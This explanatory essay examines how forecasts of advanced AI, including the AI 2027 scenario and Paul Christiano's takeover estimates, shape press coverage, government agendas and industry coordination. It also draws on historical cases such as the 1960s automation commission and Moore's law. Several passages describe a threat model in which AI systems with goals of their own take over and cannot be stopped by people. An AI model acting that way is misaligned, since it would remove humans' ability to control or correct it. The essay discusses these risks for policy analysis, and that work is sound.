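Since August, as the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* explains, the group's dates have also assumed that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. This deals with Jonas's problem, because a slowdown imposed by governments would not prove the dates wrong. A forecaster whose date passes could still point to some delay and say the condition had failed, but deliberate slowdowns are usually public, so an outsider should be able to check that excuse.

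### Who read it in Washington

Lifland says the reaction was larger than he expected, at about the 90th percentile of his guesses. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the readers included Vice President JD Vance. In a New York Times interview in May 2025, Vance had mentioned reading Kokotajlo's work. When the interviewer asked whether the government could pause AI if it seemed to be getting out of control, Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause.

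In AI 2027, fear of China leads American officials to cut corners on safety, so a reader can take the scenario as an argument for making a deal with China or for beating it. It was meant as an argument for a deal. Vance's answer was closer to wanting to beat China, but he hardly needed the scenario to give him that idea, since American politicians had been talking about a race with China for years. Nobody has shown that reading it changed any of his decisions.

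In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published a second scenario, *AI 2040*, which it calls "a recommendation, not a prediction". In it, the American and Chinese governments together delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to Axios, the proposals include slower research, more openness from the laboratories, and a wider spread of power across companies and countries. Most warnings combine forecast and advice, but the group put its advice in a separate document, so readers can reject the plan and still accept the forecast, or the reverse.

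### Christiano's three years

Paul Christiano led work on AI safety at OpenAI and later at the American government's AI Safety Institute. He had long believed that AI would develop fairly gradually and that people would make it safe. According to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026), he said in September 2026 that he now saw a meaningful risk of losing control of AI "in the very near term" and that he was joining OpenAI's non-profit to help reduce it.

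He gave the Hinton Lectures in Toronto that November. Wells (2026) reports in *Driverless* that he opened with what he considered his most important point, that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover" within three years. By this he meant that AI systems with goals of their own would run the world, and that people could no more stop them than an ordinary person could stop the American military. He put the chance at roughly 50 percent if development went on as fast as possible, but hoped the real figure was lower because governments might intervene.

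A week later he gave the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel more figures. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he put the risk of an AI takeover over the next year closer to 10% than to 1%, and above 10% if developers raced ahead without precautions. He also saw about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year unless the industry slowed down. *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026) summarises this as an AI powerful enough to overthrow the government.

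Along with his dates, Christiano asks laboratories to stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect those algorithms from theft, which he thinks would take months and perhaps as long as a year. He asks this because a company might later see its AI going wrong and want to slow down, but couldn't risk it if a rival country had already stolen its methods. The request makes much less sense without a near date, because a company that expects superintelligence in 2045 can fix its security while continuing its research.

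His evidence included hundreds of mathematical results that AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic had produced in about a month. He also cited METR's work on Anthropic. The AI Futures Project had relied on METR's estimate for its own revision that same week, so if METR is badly wrong, both warnings lose part of their support.

The press exaggerated this warning, as it had the scenario. Wells's article includes the line that AI will "probably kill most of us", which is stronger than anything he quotes Christiano saying. Christiano had put a takeover at even odds in the fastest case, and thought it reasonably likely that many people would die if one happened. Constantin's headline was closer to Christiano's words, but readers are most likely to remember the phrase "next year" from it.

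### What a quiet year would prove

Someone might be undecided between Christiano, who gives a 10% chance of an AI takeover in the next year, and a sceptic who gives 1%. If she starts out thinking each equally likely to be right and the year passes without a takeover, her confidence in Christiano should fall only slightly, from 50% to about 48%, because he had given that outcome 90% and the sceptic had given it 99%. If a forecaster had instead given a 50% chance of a takeover within three years of full-speed AI development, and a sceptic had given 3%, three such years without a takeover would still leave her about 34% confident in the forecaster.

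Toby Ord, in his essay for Forethought, writes that academics may hope people take a named year as a median, but most take it as "the moment they are allowed to start complaining". He expects some of these complaints in 2027, because so many news outlets reported the scenario as a sharp prediction. He also fears that everyone who worries about AI, including those who never gave a date, will lose credibility and have less influence if the danger arrives in the 2030s.

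Lifland admits the title drew more attention to the year than the team expected. He still thinks it did more good than harm, because many readers rightly came to believe that powerful AI could arrive quickly.

For *Future Shock or Future Shrug?*, the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang told randomly chosen groups of Americans that experts expected transformative AI by 2026, 2030 or 2060. The nearer dates made little difference to the policies people supported. This counts against the idea that a near date is enough to make the public demand action, though the forecasts concerned jobs, and a date for an AI takeover might frighten people more.

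The best evidence on missed dates comes from weather forecasting. Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn (2015) had volunteers decide each night whether to pay for salting a town's roads, with advice that was sometimes a false alarm. Frequent false alarms made people less willing to follow the advice, though reducing them slightly didn't help much. Telling people the probability of frost made them more willing to follow the advice and improved their decisions. If this carries over to AI, forecasters like Christiano are right to give percentages, and the problem is headlines that leave them out. But it may not carry over, because the volunteers could learn what 30% meant over dozens of nights, and nobody will be able to observe dozens of AI takeovers.

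### People who share the fear and dislike the dates

Holly Elmore leads PauseAI US, which campaigns for an indefinite halt to the development of the most powerful models. She argues that people have known for years that the risk is too high and too close, and that most new estimates of when powerful AI will arrive should not change what anybody does. She thinks people keep discussing timelines because it feels like a game with a right answer. She has seen people abandon projects that might have peaked in 2029 for quicker and worse ones, as if only work finished before the median forecast date counted. She adds that dates frighten newcomers and lead them to quibble with the forecast instead of facing the evidence behind it.

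Elmore accepts that a good forecast can help reach the public. Her argument is strongest for her own campaign, since she would ask for the same halt whether the danger were three years away or ten. It is weaker for people who must choose between actions that take different amounts of time, or who, like Christiano, want a pause of limited length. Her critics reply that most people in a position to act don't yet share her view, and that careful forecasting has already persuaded some of them, including some in governments.

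In *Powerless Predictions*, Anton Leicht, who writes about the politics of AI, agrees with Elmore that forecasts have done little to change what campaigners do, but he wants campaigners to use them more. He thinks the forecasts are often right about the direction of events, but that hardly anyone works on turning them into political strategy. He blames this for several defeats after 2023, when safety advocates failed to foresee that AI's growing economic value would turn governments against regulation, and lost credibility by exaggerating the harm that the models of the time could do.

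Leicht's remedy depends on policy windows, short periods after a shocking event when politicians are open to new laws. An organisation can use a window only if it has prepared for that kind of event. One that expects AI to destroy jobs should build ties with trade unions now, while one that expects a terrorist to misuse AI needs different allies. He therefore wants each organisation to prepare for one forecast, accepting that some will choose wrongly and become nearly useless. Funders can spread their money across organisations with different forecasts so that at least one is ready whatever happens.

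Staking everything on one forecast is demanding for an organisation's staff, and it gives the organisation a strong reason not to notice when the forecast is failing. Leicht would probably answer that organisations that don't bet on a forecast aren't ready for any outcome. He also warns that forecasts nobody uses risk becoming "at best a vanity exercise and at worst a self-fulfilling prophecy".

### Is the warning an advertisement?

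Lee Vinsel, who studies the history of technology at Virginia Tech, coined the word criti-hype in a 2021 essay. He was mainly attacking academics and journalists who believed what companies said about their products and merely swapped the promised benefits for dangers. Others have since turned the word against the industry itself. Jones (2026), in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, uses it for companies that criticise themselves in order to advertise the power of their technology. Put together, the charge runs like this:

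1. People who warn of catastrophe take the advertised power of AI for granted.
2. Talk of catastrophe makes AI look powerful, and so helps to sell it.
3. The people who give the warnings gain from the sales.
4. The public should therefore discount what they say.

People differ in whether they take AI's power for granted. Jones, writing in October 2026 for the British campaign Pull the Plug, says there is no evidence of AI improving itself. That claim was already doubtful, and METR's estimate a month later was evidence of at least the early stages of self-improvement. The people who issued the November warnings cited measurements that others can challenge, rather than repeating a press release. Jones himself calls the existential threat "very real" and names AI that builds bioweapons or attacks infrastructure, so he objects to the scale and vagueness of the claims.

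The idea that fear sells is plausible but poorly tested. Some customers and investors may well think that a dangerous machine must be capable. Others will avoid it, as Anthropic's advisers seem to have feared when they drafted its share offering. A warning can also help sales even if the speaker doesn't intend it to, so we couldn't judge anyone's sincerity from a finding that fear sells.

The claim that people gain from their warnings fits some of them and not others. It fits the company heads who signed the 2023 extinction statement and went on building AI, and it fits Musk, who signed the pause letter the same month he set up xAI. Someone who expects everyone to refuse a pause risks little by asking for one. But when Kokotajlo left OpenAI, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he believed he would lose shares worth most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later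 said that it would not take them. Elmore's campaign, if it succeeded, would shut down the business that her warnings supposedly promote.

David Krueger, a professor of machine learning at the University of Montreal, told Canadian parliamentarians that human extinction from AI was a taboo subject for most of his time in the field, and that researchers feared for their careers if they raised it. He had been worried about it since 2012, before AI companies had chatbots to sell.

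Most people who warn about AI have some interest of their own. Campaigners need donations, and writers need readers. Jonas Vollmer, whom Alexander lists among the AI Futures Project's team, works for a venture capital firm that invested early in Anthropic. Christiano sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, though he stresses that he speaks as a private citizen. He is asking OpenAI to stop some of its most valuable research immediately, so he is probably not trying to raise the company's value.

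A speaker's gain from a warning makes their word weaker evidence, but it doesn't affect measurements that other people can repeat, so it goes too far to conclude that the public should discount the warning. Jones mostly makes the more modest request that journalists stop repeating round numbers and ask where they come from. When Evan Hubinger of Anthropic gave AI a 10% chance of killing everyone within about ten years, Jones wanted to know how it would happen and what the evidence was. A reporter could fairly put the same questions to Hinton, who left Google in 2023 to speak freely and who called 10% "a not unreasonable estimate".

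## How do forecasts shape what governments argue about?

A reporter can ask Hinton where his 10% comes from, but a government that hears the figure must first decide whether to spend any time on the question. Political scientists call influence over that decision agenda-setting, as distinct from influence over which answer wins. Bernard Cohen, an American political scientist, observed in 1963 that newspapers often fail to influence what people think but are very good at influencing what they think about.

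Forecasts seem well suited to setting agendas, because a legislature can hold only so many hearings a year and a predicted crisis sounds more urgent than a slow problem. But officials act for many reasons, so what a government does after a forecast may be unrelated to it. The best evidence that a forecast mattered is an official citing it. If the government acted before the forecast came out, the forecast did not cause that action.

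### The automation scare

American unemployment rose from 5.0% in June 1959 to 7.1% in May 1961, after a recession. According to Conversable Economist (2014), *Time* magazine reported in February 1961 that many labour experts blamed much of the unemployment on automation, and quoted one who ranked automation as the nation's second most important problem, after peace. That May, President Kennedy asked Congress for money to retrain several hundred thousand workers. Garvey notes that a government bibliography listed more than 800 publications on the effects of automation from 1956 to 1963.

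Experts disagreed about the cause of unemployment. The American Interest (2020) describes expansionists, who blamed weak demand for goods, and structuralists, who blamed the machines. Expansionists would cut taxes so that people bought more, while structuralists would retrain workers or find some other way to support them.

The most radical forecast came from the Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution (1964), a group of writers, academics, trade unionists and activists. The revolution that most concerned them was "cybernation", the combination of computers with self-regulating machines. They reasoned that such machines could produce almost unlimited goods with less and less human labour, and they expected private companies to create no significant number of new jobs in the coming years. But most people could buy goods only because they had jobs, so as the jobs disappeared, people would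 be poor while factories stood idle. They therefore wanted the government to guarantee everyone an adequate income as a right, and to plan and encourage cybernation.

Garvey argues that the promises of Simon, Newell and other AI pioneers contributed directly to these fears, that the committee then petitioned President Johnson, and that Johnson set up a national commission later that year. The first claim is plausible but hard to confirm, because the committee cited no AI researcher. It relied on unemployment and productivity figures, and on a remark by the Secretary of Labor that new machines had, on average, skills equal to a high-school diploma.

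The dates rule out another suggestion in Garvey's account, that the petition led to the commission. Johnson's *State of the Union* (1964) had already called for a commission in January. Johnson sent his *Letter to the President of the Senate* (1964) with a draft law 13 days before the committee wrote to him, and the Senate Subcommittee on Employment and Manpower's *Nation's Manpower Revolution* (1964) records bills from the same months.

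| Date in 1964 | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 January | Johnson calls for "a high level commission on automation" |
| 15 January | Senators introduce a bill on automation |
| 9 March | Johnson sends Congress a draft law for the commission |
| 10 March | Senators introduce another bill on automation |
| 22 March | The committee sends Johnson its memorandum |
| 6 April | The White House replies that he has already asked Congress for a commission |
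| 19 August | Johnson signs the law creating the commission |

The committee knew this. In its covering letter it commended the new commissions and predicted that they would fall short.

The wider forecast of mass unemployment is much more likely to have put the commission on the agenda. Howard Bowen, its chairman, wrote that the belief that technology was a major source of unemployment had led to its creation, perhaps more than any other concern. He added that some people feared machines would eventually do all but a few jobs.

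### What the commission concluded

Johnson appointed fourteen members to the National Commission on Technology, Automation and Economic Progress, including union leaders, business executives and two economists. One of them, Thomas Watson, the head of IBM, dissociated himself from any recommendation involving computers because his company sold them. The commission published its findings in *Technology and the American Economy* (1966).

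The commission's members rejected the forecast that had helped to create it. They said the evidence did not support the idea that a "glut of productivity" would soon make paid work obsolete, and that this idea "diverts attention from the real problems". Output per hour had grown by about 2% a year before 1947 and by 3.2% a year since. At the older rate it doubled in 36 years, and at 3% it would double in about 24. The members considered the faster growth a substantial increase but not a sharp break with the past.

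The 1966 report *Technology and the American Economy* explained unemployment with simple arithmetic. For unemployment to fall, total output has to grow faster than the combined growth rates of output per worker and the workforce, less any fall in working hours. Between 1953 and 1960 output grew by only 2.4% a year, and the report calculated that another 0.4 percentage points a year would have stopped unemployment from rising. After 1960 output grew by slightly more than 4.5% a year, and unemployment fell from 5.6% to 4.1% while machines kept improving. The report concluded that technology "eliminates jobs, not work".

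They also forecast the next decade using studies they had commissioned, which suggested that a major discovery took about 14 years to reach even small-scale commercial use, and perhaps another five to have a large effect on the economy. Any invention that would matter much by 1976 should therefore already be visible in 1966.

A reviewer in The New York Review of Books objected to this kind of reasoning with an analogy to horses. Until about 1910, the number of American horses rose and their working hours fell. A national horse commission in 1907 would have extrapolated these trends and recommended enough spending to keep every horse employed, but no amount of spending could have saved the horses' jobs once cars and tractors arrived. The reviewer thought something similar could happen to human workers, though voters would not allow it. He thought the real question was how to divide income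 between workers and the owners of machines, and that the actual commission had offered imaginative answers while avoiding it.

The complaint is partly unfair, because Congress had asked the commission only about the next ten years, so the distant future was off the agenda before the members first met. They forecast well within that limit, and unemployment was down to 3.8% when their report came out. The horse argument concerned a longer period, and evidence from 1966 could not settle it.

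### An answer that outlived its question

The members rejected the committee's forecast but accepted something close to its remedy. They recommended a minimum income for every family, a government role as employer of last resort, free public education through two years beyond high school, and a national computer system to match people with jobs. The union leaders complained that the report lacked urgency.

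Politicians took up few of these ideas. An essay on the history site Bunk says the proposals were "shelved amid economic shifts and political caution". With unemployment so low, few people still worried that machines were taking all the jobs.

The income floor lasted longer because people attached it to a different problem. According to the Social Security Administration's *History of SSA During the Johnson Administration 1963-1968*, Johnson appointed another commission, on income support for the poor, in January 1968. The appointment also let him put off a decision until after that year's election. Remapping Debate (2013) reports that this commission proposed a base income of $2,400 a year for a family of four. By the time it reported, in late 1969, President Nixon had offered a smaller plan with a work requirement, which provided $1,600 for a family of four with no other income. The House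 passed Nixon's plan by 243 to 155 in April 1970, but it died in the Senate.

Remapping Debate lists the 1964 memorandum among the sources of support for a guaranteed income, but gives more weight to the rediscovery of poverty, to social movements, and to discontent with welfare on both the left and the right. Milton Friedman, a conservative economist, had worked out his own version in the 1940s, long before the automation scare. So the forecast of mass unemployment drew some early attention to a guaranteed income, but it passed the House because of other arguments.

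### The claim that China is racing

Governments usually respond quickly to claims that they are in a technological race, because such claims raise questions about national security. The Fifth Generation campaign of the 1980s relied on this, and so did American physicists a few years later. Audétat (2022), in *Promising Technosciences in the Economy of Attention*, recounts a study by the sociologist Ulrike Felt of how the press in four countries covered high-temperature superconductors after 1986. Although researchers at IBM's Zurich laboratory had made the discovery, Swiss, German and Austrian newspapers mostly wrote about the technical details, while American newspapers wrote about future applications and competition with Japan. Felt argues that this was because American universities knew they needed public support to get public money.

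In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made 32 recommendations. The top one, MeriTalk reports, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The commission defined AGI as systems at least as good as people in every cognitive domain that would also "usurp the sharpest human minds at every task". A machine that equalled an average person at everything would meet the first half of this definition but not the second, so it is unclear when the race would end.

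Jacob Helberg, one of the commissioners, told Reuters that China was racing towards AGI. But the commission's report, which is almost 800 pages long, offers no evidence for this and mentions AGI only in connection with the recommendation. In 2017, China's government published a plan to become the "world's primary AI innovation center" by 2030. The plan was ambitious industrial policy that included a target for the size of the AI industry and a promise of laws to regulate it, but it did not commit China to building AGI. Garvey overstates the plan by describing it as a goal of world domination in AI. Some Chinese companies do aim to build AGI, and DeepSeek says so openly.

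Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who proposed the project, told Axios (2025) that he thought everyone was heading towards AGI and that the United States had to be first. He had told his colleagues to assume that "at any time we are going to be surprised" by China's progress, and not to wait for the intelligence agencies to report it. A forecast that AGI was coming therefore prompted the recommendation, which makes no sense without one, but Kuiken did not cite a date or a particular forecaster. Aschenbrenner's essays had argued for a similar national effort five months earlier, but nothing in Kuiken's account shows that they gave him the idea.

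Kuiken's argument allows for secrecy, since a rival government might well hide such a project, but no finding by the intelligence agencies could count against it. In January 2025, two months after the recommendation, DeepSeek released a model that came close to the best American ones, which surprised many Americans and made Kuiken's advice look better. The release showed that a Chinese company was closer than they had thought, but it didn't show that the Chinese government had joined a race.

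The original Manhattan Project also began with a race claim. Audétat tells how the physicist Leo Szilard read H. G. Wells's 1914 novel about atomic bombs and later warned that others had to build one before the Nazis did. The fear was reasonable, but in late 1944 Allied investigators found that Germany was far from having a bomb, and the Americans kept building theirs.

### Can talk of a race start one?

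Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, separate the dangers of talking about a race from the dangers of running or winning one. They argue that the talk can do harm even if nobody is racing yet. Each government hears the other described as a ruthless competitor, so offers of cooperation look naive and caution looks like falling behind. Either side may then speed up as a precaution, which the other sees as proof that the race was real. The forecast would then have fulfilled itself, and both sides would have reason to cut corners on safety.

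The missile gap of the late 1950s partly shows how forecasts shape government debate. American politicians, including Kennedy, warned that the Soviet Union had far more long-range nuclear missiles than the United States. Intelligence in 1961 showed that the Soviets had about four, while the Americans had dozens. By then, the claim had helped Kennedy win the presidency and strengthened the case for a large American build-up, which gave Soviet planners more reason to build more missiles of their own.

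The evidence on AI is thinner so far. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, and China has since put more effort into making its own. But China is responding to the policy, and only indirectly to the talk that helped justify it. The Chinese government's main AI plan of August 2025, called "AI Plus", is mostly about spreading existing AI through industry and public services. If China's government starts a national AGI project, it will be hard to tell whether American talk caused it, because progress in AI would give any large country a reason to try.

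### What officials have done with AGI forecasts

In November 2025 President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, which his order called "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". The phrase echoes the commission's recommendation of the year before, but this is weak evidence of influence, because the mission is a government platform for using AI in scientific research and many American politicians invoke the Manhattan Project to convey seriousness.

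Congress used AGI forecasts more directly the next month, when it asked for them in its annual defence law. The law ordered the Pentagon to set up a committee to study how AI might develop towards AGI over several time horizons, and what rival countries were doing. Congress put the question on the agenda without adopting the commission's answer, since the law did not commit the Pentagon to building anything.

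President Trump's statements in 2026 show, too, that forecasts can raise a question without settling the answer. The Associated Press's *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026) reports that on 14 September he dismissed the fear that AI could destroy humanity. The warnings had plainly reached him, though he rejected them. The Washington Examiner's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026) reports that three weeks later he created an AI task force under the director of national intelligence. Its name uses the forecasters' word, superintelligence. The warnings may have changed his mind, but congressional elections were a month away, and the order of events doesn't show which mattered more.

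In November, Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026) quoted Trump as saying "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China. Unlike in 2024, the race claim was a reason to reject strict answers to a question that other people's warnings had raised.

The evidence is clearer for António Guterres, the UN secretary-general. Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026) covers his call on 23 November for a global framework to manage AI's risks. He made it in the same month as Christiano's lecture and the AI Futures Project's earlier dates, but he had been asking for international oversight since at least June 2023. He told reporters then that the alarm was loudest from AI's developers, who had compared it to the risk of nuclear war, and that the world had to take them seriously. He was referring to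 the one-sentence extinction statement, published two weeks earlier. Because he cited the warning as his reason, this is strong evidence that it influenced him in 2023. The one-year deadline was new, and we don't know where he got it.

Researchers who study how officials use AGI forecasts think they use them too little. Sarma and colleagues, in their review for RAND, say that a 20% chance of some event tells an official hardly anything about whether a particular policy would change the odds. They recommend treating AGI forecasts as planners treat a war over Taiwan, which they prepare for without first agreeing how likely it is. They also want governments to fix in advance the events that would make them reconsider, such as AI automating more than half of AI research. (Large language models did most of the drafting of the review, under the direction of human researchers.)

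The review also points out that two people who accept the same forecast may want opposite policies because they weigh security and innovation differently. So even a perfect forecaster might get governments to discuss the right subject but fail to persuade them what to do about it.

### Do forecasts of catastrophe crowd out present harms?

In 2023 Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two colleagues replied to the open letter asking for a pause in AI training. They said it distracted from harm that AI was already doing, such as exploiting workers and reproducing prejudice. If governments have limited attention, a forecast of extinction may leave them less time to discuss biased hiring systems, even if both concerns are justified.

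*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), by Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich, reports three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Hoes and Gilardi registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to choose an analysis afterwards because it gives a favorable result. Some participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, while others read about its immediate harms, such as bias and misinformation, or about its benefits. The participants then said how much various risks worried them.

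The headlines about catastrophe made participants more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which concerned them much more to begin with. This is good evidence against the simplest version of the charge, that worrying about one danger makes people worry less about another.

The experiments can't show what happens in a legislature. A person can be very worried about both extinction and bias, but a committee that spends a morning on extinction can't spend it on bias. Legislators also hear from lobbyists and constituents and depend on a few staff to draft bills, whereas the participants read some headlines once and didn't have to choose between issues. A better test would count hearings, bills and enforcement budgets for present harms before and after a prominent warning, and compare them with countries or committees where the warning got less attention. Even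 that would be difficult, because a warning might also draw in new legislators who then take up AI's other problems.

Forecasts might also narrow the debate by leaving voters less to decide. *Creating certainty where there is none* (Garibay-Petersen, Lorimer and Menzat, 2025) examines 31 texts about AI, mostly from the year after ChatGPT's release, by prominent technology commentators. Thirteen were enthusiastic, ten predicted catastrophe, and the rest were mixed or critical. The paper argues that these texts often leave voters less to decide by treating a particular future as settled and crediting AI with decisions that people make. It shows well how people write about AI, but it does not study any actual decision. The 2023 warnings it calls catastrophist also led many people to demand that governments intervene, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that such forecasts leave less room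 for politics.

### A rival forecast with its own agenda

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published *AI as Normal Technology* in April 2025, the same month *AI 2027* came out. They call their view a description of present AI, a prediction about its future, and a recommendation for how to treat it.

"AI as Normal Technology" predicts that AI will change the world as much as electricity did, but over decades. It separates three stages: researchers improve the methods, companies turn them into products, and people and organisations learn to use the products. Fast progress in the first stage doesn't make the third one fast. Factory owners needed about forty years to get the full benefit of electric motors because they first had to redesign their buildings and how their staff worked. Hospitals and courts, where mistakes are dangerous, will have good reason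 to adopt AI even more slowly.

*AI as Normal Technology* uses its forecast to argue for resilience, meaning making society better able to absorb accidents and misuse. It recommends that governments monitor how people use AI, require reports of failures, protect whistleblowers and strengthen defences against hacking. It opposes restricting powerful models to a few trusted companies, because this would concentrate power and leave everyone exposed if one of them failed. Someone who believes *AI 2027* would worry much more about who controls the most advanced model in a single critical year, and about whether the United States and China can agree to slow down.

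The dispute is mainly about whether AI that speeds up AI research can keep advancing quickly despite the slow institutions around it. The evidence since then is mixed. METR estimates that Anthropic's progress has doubled in speed, mostly because of AI, which supports the fast forecast within one company. Output and employment across the economy have not changed much, which is closer to what Narayanan and Kapoor expected. Resilience would help in either future, but much less if the danger is a system that nobody can stop.

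The two groups later looked for policies that did not depend on who was right. In a joint article in the magazine *Asterisk* in November 2025, they agreed that if powerful AGI arrived soon, it would not be a normal technology. They also agreed that companies should be more open about their models, and that governments should watch for any company secretly using AI to speed up its own research.

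## When does a forecast help people act together?

Kokotajlo's group and its critics could agree on some policies without agreeing on a date, but companies that depend on one another's products often have to agree on one. A data centre is worth little without chips and electricity. Chip factories and power stations take years to build, so their owners must commit before they know whether everyone else will be ready. Sociologists of expectations argue that a shared forecast can coordinate such companies even if they learn nothing about the technology from it.

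### Five firms and a forecast

Suppose five firms must each decide, without consulting the others, whether to invest 1 unit in a new technology. Each investor gets 3 units back if at least three of the five invest, and nothing otherwise. Because a successful investment returns three times the stake, a firm should invest if it thinks the chance that at least two of the other four will invest is above one-third.

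Suppose each firm believes that each of the other four will invest with probability 0.2, independently. The chance that none of them invests is 0.8⁴, or about 0.41, and the chance that exactly one does is 4 × 0.2 × 0.8³, also about 0.41. The chance that two or more invest is therefore only about 0.18, so every firm stays out, although each would have made a profit of 2 if they had all invested.

Then a trade association trusted by all five firms predicts that the technology will be in wide use within five years. The firms already know as much about the technology as the association does. But each firm also knows that the other four have read the forecast, and now puts their chance of investing at 0.4.

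| Chance that each other firm invests | Chance that at least two of the four do | Expected return on 1 unit | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.18 | 0.54 | Stay out |
| 0.3 | 0.35 | 1.04 | Invest |
| 0.4 | 0.52 | 1.57 | Invest |

All five invest, the technology arrives, and the association seems to have known something.

The firms invest once their probability estimate reaches about 0.29. A forecast that raises the estimate from 0.28 to 0.30 therefore leads them to invest, while one that raises it from 0.05 to 0.25 does not. The same forecast can affect their decision in one year but not in another, depending on how close they already were to investing.

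If the technology can't work, the forecast costs the five firms 5 units. Firms that suspect this will be more careful, but less so as they become more confident that the others will invest. A firm that thinks each of the others has a 40% chance of investing should join only if it thinks the technology has at least a 64% chance of working. If it is certain that the others will invest, a one-in-three chance is enough. Firms that are confident in one another's plans can therefore invest despite doubts about the technology, and if those doubts are right, they all lose money at once.

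### Two forecasts that are both right

In this example, a forecaster who announces that no firm will invest is right, and so is one who announces that all five will. Economists have worried about such cases for a century. Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible, because people who hear a forecast may act in ways that make it false. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani answered that a public forecast can be correct even when people react to it, and Herbert Simon reached the same conclusion that year.

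Suppose 70% of power companies would build extra capacity if they heard that nobody else was going to. For every ten percentage points of building that a forecaster predicts, another 4% of the companies hold back because they fear a glut. If the forecaster predicts 70%, only 42% will build, but a forecast of 50% will be correct. Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon used a theorem from topology to prove that an accurate forecast exists as long as people's reactions change smoothly with the forecast.

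Computer scientists now call this subject performative prediction. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proves that a forecaster can efficiently find calibrated forecasts by publishing many forecasts and learning from the results, even if people react abruptly to them. Forecasts are calibrated if, for example, events given a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time.

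Perdomo also shows that calibrated forecasts can be very poor. Imagine that backers give half-hearted support to any project rated at 50%, so half of those projects fail, but fully support any project rated at 100%, so all of those succeed. A forecaster who rates every project at 50% is perfectly calibrated but can't tell a success from a failure. Rating them all at 100% would be just as well calibrated, and always right. Perdomo's objection is about accuracy, but it also applies to people's welfare. The five firms miss out on a combined profit of 10 units if they believe the correct forecast that nobody will invest.

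The method for finding calibrated forecasts needs many similar cases, but most large AI milestones happen only once. Still, the result shows that if people act on a forecaster's numbers, even a perfect score doesn't prove that the forecaster described the only possible future.

### Moore's law as a timetable

In 1965 Gordon Moore, then at Fairchild Semiconductor, forecast that a single chip could hold 65,000 components by 1975, which meant doubling the number every year from about 64. According to *2015*, a Computer History Museum page on the forecast's fiftieth anniversary, Moore originally wanted to encourage customers to design computers around the newest chips. In 1975 he reported that the industry had kept up, and he slowed his forecast to a doubling every two years. At that rate, chips would have 32 times as many components after ten years, instead of about 1,000 times as many.

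The forecast came true in that first decade, before the industry planned around it. Chipmakers already had a good reason to shrink components, because doing so made each one cheaper, so the trend probably would have started without the forecast.

Chipmakers turned Moore's law into a formal timetable in the 1990s. As Sarma and colleagues recount, the American industry's trade association used it as the baseline for its technology roadmap, so that companies, investors and governments could plan research together. Associations in Europe, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan joined later. Their members faced much the same problem as the five firms, because a factory that prints smaller transistors needs new light sources, lenses, chemicals and measuring instruments, which different companies make. A supplier that is ready two years before the others has nobody to sell to. The roadmap listed the dimensions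 chips were supposed to reach each year and marked in red those that nobody yet knew how to manufacture.

Moore wrote in 1996 that a trend like this becomes "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because companies know they will fall behind if they leave the curve. The motive he describes is fear of rivals, whereas firms in the example invest because other people's investment makes their own profitable. The chip industry had both motives. Suppliers invested because they expected chipmakers to buy, and chipmakers bought because they expected their competitors to buy too.

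For years Moore was too embarrassed to use the name "Moore's law". In an interview quoted in van Gerven's *Gordon Moore (1929-2023) saw the future*, he said he relaxed once the law had become something that "almost drove the semiconductor industry rather than just recording its progress".

It is hard to say how much of the progress was caused by belief in Moore's law. Mollick (2006) points out that the evidence is circular, because companies used the law to set production goals and people then took meeting those goals as proof of the law. Mollick also finds that the law fits the industry's actual performance badly. A chip with 65,000 components in 1975 that doubled every two years would have had about 67 million by 1995. Intel's Pentium processor had nearly 5 million transistors that year, according to the Computer History Museum's *1965*. Memory chips, which pack transistors more densely,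 came much closer, so people could say that the law held if they counted the right kind of chip.

The best case that the roadmaps had an effect comes from the mid-1990s, soon after they began, when chipmakers started to introduce new generations of manufacturing technology about every two years instead of every three. In the National Academies' *Productivity and Cyclicality in Semiconductors* (2004), the economist Kenneth Flamm links the faster fall in chip prices to technical changes in those years, and traces them partly to the institutions that companies had built for joint research. He expected the unusually fast fall to be temporary. Chipmakers were also competing harder at the time, so the roadmaps may account for only part of the speedup.

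### What the roadmap could not do

When companies across an industry follow a shared timetable, they can all make the same mistake. Around 2000, the semiconductor industry's roadmap included a plan to print chips with light of a shorter wavelength, 157 nanometres, and suppliers spent years developing lenses and chemicals for it. Intel dropped the idea in 2003, after engineers found that a film of water between the lens and the chip let them keep using the 193-nanometre light they already had. Most of the suppliers' work was wasted, although they had done it competently.

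Coordination also failed when suppliers stopped trusting the date. In 2008 Intel, Samsung and the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC announced that they aimed to start using larger silicon wafers, 450 millimetres across, in 2012. Many toolmakers had paid to develop equipment for the previous size years before the orders came, and they were reluctant to do it again. Chip factories still use 300-millimetre wafers. In terms of the example, three of the largest customers could not raise the toolmakers' estimates enough to make investing worthwhile.

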